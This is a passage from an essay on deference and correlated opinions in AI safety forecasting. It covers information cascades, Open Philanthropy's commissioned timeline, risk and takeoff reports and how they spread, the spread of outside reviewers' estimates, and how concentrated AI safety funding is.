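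Because a cascade rests on little information, it is easy to break. In the 70% example, one public report against the crowd, if it were as reliable as a single private signal, would be enough to make the next doubter follow their own signal again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing dissent, which survives small shocks. So a consensus that survives a steady run of contrary news is probably not a cascade. People may instead have good evidence for it, or they may be afraid to disagree.

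The model fits AI strategy only loosely. People in the field state probabilities and publish long arguments, which give others much more information than a bare choice to adopt or reject. But many decisions that newcomers can see, such as which jobs people take and which projects they fund, are closer to bare choices.

Chains of hearsay exist in AI strategy. One commenter on Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach some threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of those trusted people gave the same answer and added that they had heard the prediction from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. The dozen had good reason to trust him, but anyone who counted theirs as a dozen independent opinions would have been much too confident.

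### Experiments on influence

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. They secretly chose one of two urns. One contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained the reverse. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses made a cascade possible, one formed roughly three times out of four. In some of these cascades, participants settled on the wrong urn.

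Cascades were less likely to last in later experiments with longer queues. With 40 people in a queue, the theory predicts a cascade essentially every time, but one formed and persisted in only 8 of 116 sequences. Some participants followed their own draw when, under the theory, they should have copied earlier choices. This apparent mistake gave the people behind them new information.

People who estimate a quantity can also move part of the way towards other people's answers without copying them. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

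Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that the harm depends on whether influence is centralised. They asked groups of 40 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In some groups, each person saw a few others' answers and everyone had equal influence. The average estimate in these groups improved because people who started near the truth revised their answers less and drew the others towards them. In other groups, everyone saw one central person's answers. The average moved towards that person's guess, and improved only when that was also towards the truth.

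The good result in the decentralised groups depends on accurate people revising their estimates less than others do. That is plausible for estimating calories, since people who cook a lot will tend to know that they are good at it. It is much less clear that the people most stubborn about the date of transformative AI are also the most accurate, so spreading influence more evenly might help less with those forecasts.

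### Who people deferred to in 2022

When Clarke wrote about deference in October 2022, few people who reported AI timelines seemed to have worked them out themselves. Clarke suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's forecasts as independent impressions, when the community's knowledge might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". To identify these people, Clarke surveyed users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines, and 91 people answered.

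Two answers stood far above the rest. One was the respondents themselves, meaning their own "inside view" or independent impression. The other was Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who wrote the funder's biological anchors report on timelines. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came four people, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario
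- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy

Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Clarke and a colleague then grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Their "Open Philanthropy" group contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. They said they meant nothing substantive by that label. They put Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation he co-founded, and left Kokotajlo on his own. Three of the five most-named people were in the Open Philanthropy group, so a respondent who consulted all three would have received fewer than three independent opinions.

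The survey has serious limits. Anyone could answer, and those who did may not resemble other forum users, let alone everyone who works on AI strategy. It recorded only an order of preference, so a respondent who gave Cotra nearly all the weight looks the same as one who gave her slightly more than the next person. It also could not trace indirect influence, since someone who named a minor figure might have been deferring to a person who deferred to Cotra.

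The popularity of "inside view" as an answer deserves particular doubt. One reader pointed out that it is embarrassing to admit you have no view of your own, even in an anonymous survey, and suggested that the results might show only whom people *claim* to defer to. A LessWrong user who had taken part could not remember whether they had chosen "inside view" but thought they might have, because they were eager to have one. They wrote that they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. They suspected that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them even when they thought they were judging for themselves.

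These answers date from the month before ChatGPT appeared, and newer evidence is mostly anecdotal. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to engineers there and at METR, because they have much more hands-on experience with the most capable systems. Anyone who still defers to her on timelines is therefore partly deferring to them.

In early 2025 Cotra also noted that AI agents were still useless to her and she couldn't tell whether this was a warning sign. She was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it was not a big deal. Like the third person in the cascade, she put other people's judgement above her own observation, but unlike that person, she told everyone what she had observed, so her readers could weigh it themselves.

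### The case for deferring

Lewis raised the problem of double-counting in an essay that defends a strong form of deference. He argues that on nearly every question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally good judge. In his view, if the relevant experts agree, you should believe them, however good your own arguments seem.

He argues mainly from symmetry. Suppose Oliver knows nothing about trees except that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable judges of them. Over thousands of trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by favouring either one. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should average their estimates too. If Adam then moves back towards his original 80% because of the shape of the leaves, he will count that evidence twice, since the 80% already reflects it.

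Experts have sometimes been wrong when a maverick was right. Lewis replies that mavericks are wrong more often, and that even the best contrarians he knows of do better than chance but aren't right most of the time. He asks people who dismiss a field's experts as biased why they would be any less biased themselves. In the discussion of *in defence of epistemic modesty*, he credits the rationalist community with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". An admirer of the community could answer that its record on AI is what matters here, though one success is limited evidence.

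Deference also saves time, since nobody can investigate every question. *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) observes that many effective altruists came to the movement through GiveWell, which exists to spare donors from evaluating charities themselves. Owen Cotton-Barratt adds in *Deferring* that people may defer to an authority in order to coordinate, even if they don't think the authority knows better. A researcher may work on her employer's strategy for this reason, so her choice of project is weak evidence of what she believes.

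One philosophical objection is that strong modesty is self-defeating. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept it, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis exempts the rules about modesty from modesty and admits that this is inelegant.

In AI strategy, the more serious difficulty is deciding who the experts are. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether far more powerful explosives are coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, you have to decide whether the question is about explosives or physics, which already means studying the subject yourself. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion of Lewis's essay, similarly argued that deciding who counts as your equal on a question takes a lot of knowledge about it.

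AI timelines present the same choice. Thousands of published AI researchers have expected full automation much later than AI safety leaders do, so a consistently modest safety leader would seem obliged to move towards the researchers' view. One reason to hesitate is that people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. In one earlier survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level AI in 40 years, but when the question asked for the probability of human-level AI in 40 years, the median answer was 30%. But Lewis warns about this kind of reason for discounting experts, and it supports the safety leaders only if they forecast better themselves. Modesty alone gives little support to deferring within one's own community.

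### The costs of deferring

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris accepted the argument for working on AI safety as soon as he heard it, and he still believed its conclusion ten years later. But he had not noticed how much the argument assumed, he explains in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Shlegeris, 2020). For instance, it assumed that people could do useful safety research without knowing how future AI would work. He thinks there are good answers to objections to such assumptions, but he worries that people who don't know which steps they have taken on trust may fail to recognise a counterargument that ought to change their minds.

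Shlegeris also thought that EA student groups had become less sceptical since 2015, when he and his friends argued constantly about basic questions. Newcomers who only defer never practise the skill that makes experienced people worth deferring to. But he thought that someone who runs an office should not have to feel insecure about lacking a personal theory of AI risk, and that a culture that mocked people for trusting others would also be unhealthy.

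Shlegeris defended deference by writing that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this fails on exactly the issues where the movement is systematically wrong. If AI risk were not a big deal, time in the movement would make people's opinions on it worse, and members would not notice because they would share the mistake. Shlegeris answered that he had meant opinions on average, which is fair, but an average over many topics is a poor guide to any one of them. Ngo also objected that a start-up eventually runs out of money if its product is no good, while a movement that is wrong about how to do good can go on attracting money and talent.

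Outsiders might catch such a mistake, but a community can readily discount their views. A commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference". If a critic whom nobody in AI safety takes seriously says that current methods cannot produce AGI, people may become *more* confident that AGI is near, which would increase agreement within the group.

Deference can also make each person more accurate while making the group less accurate. Another reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, each person mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the average approached the truth. But unless the others were already deferring very heavily, each person would be more accurate if they just repeated the average. The reader compared this to a prisoner's dilemma.

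Under the same rule, if everyone gives 80% of the weight to the existing average, the first person's observation still makes up about 27% of the average after a thousand guesses. The effective number of opinions is about 13, compared with a thousand if nobody deferred.

Lewis accepts that nobody would discover anything if everyone always deferred. He again answers by separating the two kinds of belief. A researcher can develop an unpopular theory and argue for it in public, while privately accepting that the consensus is more likely to be right. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who reaches his own conclusions about the economy in what he calls his "worker ant" role, but thinks that if he were dictator he ought to adopt the policy most economists favour.

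This would preserve most of the benefits of deference while letting outsiders count opinions properly, but it is demanding. Lewis himself suspects that some people may be unable to spend their lives on a theory they expect to be wrong, and that good research may require some overconfidence. A commenter on Clarke's post also observed that the two kinds of belief tend to merge over time.

Shlegeris suggests a less demanding habit, borrowed from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will accept the step and check the rest. People could mark the unproved steps in their own arguments in the same way. Someone whose argument includes "I believe this because Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, says so" can go on believing it, but they and anyone they tell will know that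 the argument depends on Bostrom at that step.

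## How commissioned reports became shared assumptions

In the early 2020s, arguments about AI often borrowed steps from researchers at Open Philanthropy. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the funder asked Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Joe Carlsmith then wrote a report on AI catastrophe, and Tom Davidson wrote one on AI takeoff. Many people outside the organisation came to use their figures as a starting point.

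### Three forecasts and their weakest points

Cotra's report, known as "Bio Anchors", compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the computation available for the largest training run. She called AI transformative if it would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, when used wherever it was profitable. Her forecast took four steps:

1. She estimated how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made several guesses based on biology. One started from the human brain, and the most extreme used all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She spread her probability over these guesses and left 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.
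2. She estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. She estimated how quickly the largest training run would grow as chips became cheaper and companies spent more.
4. She calculated the chance that available computation would have caught up with the requirement by any given year.

The model estimated a probability of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median date of about 2050. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that those figures were close to her all-things-considered view at the time.

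Step 2 was the weakest part, although the biology attracted most of the attention. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective of February 2026, puts the real rate of algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, compared with 30% in her model. "Effective compute", computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, whereas the model implied 3.6.

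Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Steady growth of 3.6 times a year would take 22 years to cover it, and steady growth of 10.7 times a year would take less than 12.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities together.

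| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
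| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result "~5%", and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Shorter timelines could not fully explain the increase. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, his other four numbers would multiply to only 9.9%, so he must also have become more worried about what such systems would do once people could build them.

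His figures are judgements rather than measurements, and he asked readers to hold them "very lightly". He found premise 3 particularly hard to think about because it compares the difficulty of building two things that nobody had yet built. He did not argue for premise 1, but based it on his own forecast, which drew on expert opinion and "various recent investigations at Open Philanthropy", and he invited readers to substitute their own number. The report's estimate of the danger therefore depended partly on the funder's work on timelines.

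*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds directly on Cotra's model. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. It replaces Cotra's steady rates of progress with a model in which research spending rises as AI improves and AI does a growing share of the research. These changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

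Davidson estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2100, takeoff has a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, a 50% chance of lasting less than three years, and an 80% chance of lasting less than ten. The weakest input is the difficulty gap. He guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Crossing that gap would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold each year.

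Davidson gives good reasons to think the gap could be smaller or larger than he estimates. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests that a modest increase in scale can greatly increase ability. But people have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700 with methods that were far from able to automate the rest. His results also depend on how much computation AGI needs in total. When he lowered that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25% to 40%. In the full report on the Open Philanthropy website, he assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods, so a researcher who expects a new kind of AI would have little use for the numbers.

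### How the reports spread

Cotra posted her draft on LessWrong in September 2020, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to share its charts widely without context. She wrote that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and might contain errors. Well over a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to that post. They include reviews of AI charities, advice on careers in AI governance, an introductory AI safety guide, an overview of expert forecasts and a proposal to make "fixing adolescence" a charitable cause. Some of the posts attack the report, so a link does not imply agreement.

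Karnofsky brought the work to a wider audience in "The Most Important Century", his 2021 series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive for humanity. He explained Cotra's method "in a nutshell" and later defended it against sceptics. Some readers then relied on the report outright. The introduction to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists, among the people who might find it useful, those who "defer to the report" to determine their AI timelines.

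Carlsmith's list of premises became a template. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, began as a student's project for a course on machine-learning safety. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that matches its claims to his premises one by one. *Dissolving AI Risk* used the same chain of premises to combine estimates from the wider community, and reached a headline risk of 1.6%. A reader objected that its method of averaging, the geometric mean, was wrong for the purpose. People could reject Carlsmith's 5% estimate and still divide up the problem as he had.

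Other organisations also contributed to or discussed Davidson's report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held a talk on the draft in March 2023. A later reviewer called the report "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

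That "unfortunately" is fair. People may rely on one model because nobody has built a better one, rather than because they trust the funder that paid for it, but their errors will be correlated either way.

### Three dates from one report

Suppose a student in early 2023 asks three people when transformative AI will arrive.

- Anna says 2050. She has no view of her own and trusts Cotra, who seems to have thought about it most.
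- Ben says 2043. He got the date from Davidson's model.
- Chloe says 2030. She spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet.

The student's three dates, which average 2041, all derive from Bio Anchors. They look like independent opinions because they are spread over twenty years and come from people who may never have met. Anna adds no information to Cotra's forecast. Ben adds Davidson's work on how AI might speed up research, but keeps the idea that AGI arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold. Chloe adds her judgement about the inputs.

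If Cotra's framework is badly wrong, all three dates are unreliable. A mistaken input can also affect several of them at once. Anyone who kept the old estimate of algorithmic progress, for example, would have predicted too late a date. If the correlation between the three people's errors were 0.7, which is only a guess, their effective number of opinions would be 3/2.4, or 1.25.

Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* offered model answers for people who wanted to be open about their deference. In one, the speaker defers to Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". In another, the speaker puts new numbers into her framework and gets 2030.

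In the LessWrong discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled getting about 2030 in this way. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role.

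Yudkowsky meant this as a criticism of the model, but it also makes double-counting less of a worry. The more freely people can adjust a model, the less their dates depend on its author. Chloe's 2030 mostly reflects her own judgment, so the student should give it more separate weight than Anna's 2050. The risk of double-counting is greatest with people who keep the default settings, which is easy to do when a model looks finished.

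### The outside reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), adding some later. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to be included. The columns below follow the six premises.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Major damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
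|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | >77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
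| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | <1% | <0.1% | <0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

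Soares regrouped the argument into three steps, so his figures only roughly fit the columns. Reviewers could also give an overall figure that differed from the product of their answers. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall figure was 65%.

The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is about 3%, while the mean is about 17% because a few high estimates raise it. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on premises 1 and 6 but was moderately more pessimistic about premises 2 through 5, which made his overall estimate six times as high.

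This spread is strong evidence against simple conformity. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and several worked in or near the field, yet they did not repeat the estimate of the funder's own researcher. Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's acting director, gave one of the lowest estimates. The reviewers also could not easily copy one another, because Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) instructed them to put any comments in their own copy of the draft and to send their answers to Open Philanthropy, privately if they wished.

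The reviewers read Carlsmith's report before answering, and some of his numbers recur in their answers. Four reviewers gave the same 80% for premise 2, and Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. Some matches would happen by chance because people like round numbers, and a reviewer may have found Carlsmith's reasoning persuasive. Still, asking reviewers for their estimates before they read the report would have been a better test of their independent impressions.

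Later readers seem to have repeated the report's headline estimate far more often than the spread of reviewers' estimates, which is understandable because a single figure is easier to repeat than a table. The student summary of the report opens with the 5% estimate and its later rise above 10%. One EA Forum user looking for community estimates of each step did not know the reviewers' figures existed until someone pointed them out. Yudkowsky's December 2025 post cites only the 5%, although Soares, his colleague at MIRI, had given more than fifteen times that figure in a public review. These are a few examples rather than a count of citations.

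Readers who did see the table sometimes treated the outliers as mistakes. In the LessWrong comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reader "guffawed" at Thorstad's estimate and told people to practise calibration. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with extreme probabilities, but also found some of the numbers ridiculous.

### The main objections

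Yudkowsky objected that Bio Anchors measures the wrong thing, because brains and AI systems may use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected someone to discover a new approach that "algorithmic progress" could not represent, much as no amount of effort would have built an aeroplane before the right ideas existed. If he had to pick a direction for the error, he thought the forecast date was too late.

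Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set rough limits on the date. The limits turned out to be too tight at the early end, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now typical. Many people had also taken away the median rather than the limits.

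Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten gives both sides some credit. The new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by February 2026, and progress had continued to follow computing power, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her timelines were too long. Alexander is not a neutral judge, as he helped write *AI 2027*, the best-known of the next generation of forecasts. But his diagnosis is easy to check because Cotra published every input.

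Yudkowsky accuses Carlsmith of a "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so an argument split into enough steps will always look improbable. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, but six at 80% give 26% and six at 60% less than 5%. Kokotajlo and Soares raised the same worry in their reviews. Soares added that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right, in which case Carlsmith should have split survival into steps instead of catastrophe.

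Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns about the bias in his report and includes a version with fewer premises and another that estimates the chance that things go well. He answers that using only one or two premises can hide how many things must happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also describes his estimate as a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. These replies are reasonable, but a reader still can't tell from them which way of dividing the argument to trust.

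Garfinkel and Thorstad, by contrast, doubted the case for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power helps with almost anything. Garfinkel was wary of describing AI systems as having "objectives" at all, and thought that developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Thorstad wanted more positive argument for the claim and was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently. His estimate depends on two very small probabilities, but raising them to 10% for premise 3 and 5% for premise 5 would make his total a thousand times higher and still only 0.02%.

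Carlsmith shared part of Garfinkel's optimism. He thought it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, which was one reason he gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%. Against Thorstad, he argues that a capable planner always has a reason to gain power, whatever its goals. This argument depends on whether real systems are planners of that kind, and a reader who doubts that they are won't find the later steps very persuasive.

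Open Philanthropy then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, whose combined estimate was 1%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith says that he moved somewhat but not heavily towards their estimate. Superforecasters' poor record on AI gives some support to his caution, which could otherwise look like a believer dismissing outsiders. According to one participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. People outside a community are less likely to share its errors, but being outside it doesn't make their own errors smaller.

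### Checking and anchoring

Open Philanthropy's researchers wanted distrustful readers to be able to find their mistakes, and some readers found mistakes in Bio Anchors. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that Cotra's complicated model depended on a few rough guesses, and quoted her own admission about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later argued that this progress would be faster than she assumed, and that using single values instead of ranges had made her model overconfident. Neither could have made these criticisms if she had just announced that the answer was 2050. In 2022, Cotra herself moved her estimate to an earlier date.

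People tend to anchor on a detailed number, even when its author calls it unstable. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's date was far too late, but he called her work the best ever written on the subject and said that "everyone's timelines should be derived from variations on Ajeya's model". He also advised against averaging her model with other methods. That was sound advice for each forecaster if the model was as good as he believed, but a field that followed it would have lost the chance to find errors in the shared model by comparing it with a different method.

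There is some evidence that people close to the field had better dates before the report. In 2017 Toby Ord had eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, draw their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's answers. He published the medians in the discussion of Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their middle estimate was 2034, about sixteen years earlier than the median Cotra gave in 2020. William MacAskill also recalled that people around Open Philanthropy had shorter timelines than the report's. So the report probably did not create the belief that AI would come soon, and it may have made a later date respectable to some readers. However, eight people are a small sample, and they were forecasting AGI rather than Cotra's economic milestone.

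Yudkowsky thinks the funder did real harm by promoting the reports. He recalls its staff telling him that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the views behind its funding decisions. Several people with inside knowledge disputed this, and one said that most of the organisation's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. Karnofsky wrote publicly in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10%, as Carlsmith's published estimate had the year before.

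The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with parts of both reports but saw them as sincere attempts to put reasoning where others could challenge it. He granted that it was "kinda" confounding for the authors to work at a big funder, but thought this mattered less than having anyone do the work at all. He seems right about the decision to publish. The anchoring came largely from how readers then used the reports, and giving the reviewers' range with every mention of the 5% would have prevented much of it.

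### How the forecasts fared, and what replaced them

Cotra's model has held up better than the date she predicted with it. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, the analyst John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's version of the model and got AGI in 2030. Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, fairly points out in Cotra's defence that she was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. That is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and Barnett's own median for it was still about 2045 at the end of 2025.

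Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070, so nobody can score it yet. Davidson's takeoff times are also hard to score, because they are conditional on milestones that people will argue about. But the growth rate he used for effective compute, like Cotra's, was much too low.

In 2025 and 2026, people were more likely to start from METR's time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026, Alexander described the leading models' time horizons as rising through the range of hours and about to reach a day. These figures are more independent of Open Philanthropy's old reports than another adjustment of Cotra's spreadsheet would be, because METR tests actual systems and could have found lower figures or a stalled trend, which would have weakened the case for short timelines.

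Turning a time horizon into a date still requires guessing how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. Three weeks is about four doublings from one working day, and three months is about six. That leaves less room for error than Cotra's anchors did, though Alexander warns that METR's scale may not translate neatly into real work. Forecasters who extend METR's trend also rely on its choice of tasks, so they can all make the same error.

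*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo led it and Lifland co-authored it, so two of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers helped produce the field's next landmark. It reached career-seekers quickly through an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Its headline date has the same weakness as Carlsmith's 5%. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but by publication that median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The title featured the year even though the team stated that 2027 was not a confident prediction.

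The newer forecasters are also still in close contact. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance that powerful AI will arrive by the date Anthropic officially predicted, and thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. They can evidently read one another's drafts without all reaching Anthropic's conclusion. But if METR's tasks give a misleading picture of what AI can do, the forecasters may not discover this by commenting on one another's work.

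## How concentrated the funding is

Open Philanthropy could pay for its reports and the outside reviews because it had far more to spend on AI safety than other funders. Its share of the field's funding depends on which money one counts.

The best-known estimate comes from *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, a post from around the turn of 2025 by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided over 50% of philanthropic funding for AI safety. He also thought many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

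The two percentages measure different things. A funder could supply half of a field's money by paying half of every group's budget, or by paying for half the groups entirely and giving the rest nothing. In the second case, half the field could lose the funder's goodwill without losing any money. If Good Ventures supplied 50% of the field's money by paying 80% of some groups' budgets and none of the others', the groups it didn't fund would have three eighths of the field's money. To find out whether two particular groups depend on the same funder, one has to look at their budgets.

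### Which money to count

Rough figures for philanthropic giving, mostly from funders' own grant lists and announcements, support Todd's estimate:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
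| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $10 million | – |
| Manifund, an online grant platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform | $0 | $20 million |
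| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | $0 | $4 million |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1.78 billion** |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Good Ventures' share was smaller, because other donors provided over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year. If other donors also provided a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI funding, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the total.

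The total is uncertain because some money is counted twice, since these funders give to one another, and because the table omits donors who give privately. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares the field with climate philanthropy, which received $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, before much of the recent growth. If the true total for 2025 was $800 million, Coefficient Giving's share was 50%.

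Its staff accept the general point, and wrote that their organisation and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and that other funders could correct their blind spots. As an example, they said they had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety research more productive, and were glad that AISTOF, which has its own donors, had already begun to fund such work.

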